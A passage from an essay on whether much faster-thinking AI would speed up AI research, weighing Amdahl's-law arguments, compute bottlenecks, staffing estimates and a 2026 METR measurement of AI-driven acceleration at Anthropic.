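Every row totals 10 million years of thought per year. But a smaller, faster staff would usually achieve more, because people working in parallel get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. Greenblatt and Lifland in effect count a 50-fold increase in staff, from 4,000 to 200,000, as only 50^0.3, or about 3.2 times as much labour. If the same relationship held for another 50-fold increase, from 200,000 to 10 million, the 200,000 fast researchers would get about 15 times as much done as the 10 million slow ones.

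The table understates the cost of speed, though, because chips work less efficiently when they run a few copies very fast. For example, Fable 5.2's fast mode produces half as much text for the same money. At 10,000 times human speed, the loss of efficiency could be much larger, if the machine could reach that speed at all.

The history of science also suggests that adding more scientists brings diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of organising so many people. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A few fast minds would largely avoid the problem if poor organisation is the cause, but would still face it if the easy discoveries have run out.

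### Evidence from AI research

AI research is an important test because it happens mostly on computers, and AI that speeds it up could soon lead to better AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, forecast that AI would eventually make this research 250 and then 2,000 times faster. Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every part of the work, including collecting data and managing training runs.

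*Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, part of the same debate, gives an example with 200 kinds of activity. If AI is hardly better than people at ten of them, and these make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster. But an AI that thinks 30 times faster also does its weakest mental work 30 times faster, so the limit rises to 3,000 times if all ten activities consist of thinking. Newman accepted in *Updates from Comments on “AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law”* that he had misunderstood how capable the scenario's AI researchers were supposed to be, but he still found the highest speedups hard to believe.

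Even a perfect AI researcher needs computing power for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula that economists use for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights, and with everything measured relative to today, it is:

pace of progress = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −0.2, thinking 100 times faster makes progress 6 times faster, and thinking 10,000 times faster makes it 15 times faster. Unlimited thinking speed makes progress only about 30 times faster (0.5^(−5)).

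A commenter on the same post objects that the formula is symmetrical, so if an AI company's only computer were a man with an abacus, it would imply that modern chips would help very little. That is a good reason to distrust the exact limit, but it doesn't remove the need for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a second obstacle, which is that training each new model could take months.

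Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the usual computing power but only a week of working time instead of a year, a fifth of the staff and no researchers of above-average ability. They think a normal company would match its progress in at most a tenth of the time. They argue that if cutting time and labour slows progress that much, adding more should speed it up a lot. Their best guess is that 50 times the speed, 50 times the staff and only top researchers would together make progress about 20 times faster. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

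Measurements from 2026 show a smaller effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

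METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster. By Amdahl's law, a company would get the same speedup if AI did 41% of the work instantly, or 46% of it ten times faster, so we can't tell from this measurement whether extreme speed would help.

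It also doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effects of the number of copies or their quality. But the leading models' ordinary writing speed has hardly changed in recent years, so most of the acceleration probably came from more capable models and more copies of them. AI can evidently speed up its own development without thinking much faster than before.

Researchers still disagree about how far this will go. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's November estimate counts against the second claim. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR also found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

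In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which they use for comparison, AI with this ability works about 50 times faster than people. If these forecasts are right, people could face the dangers that Yudkowsky and Soares describe long before any machine thinks 10,000 times faster than a human.
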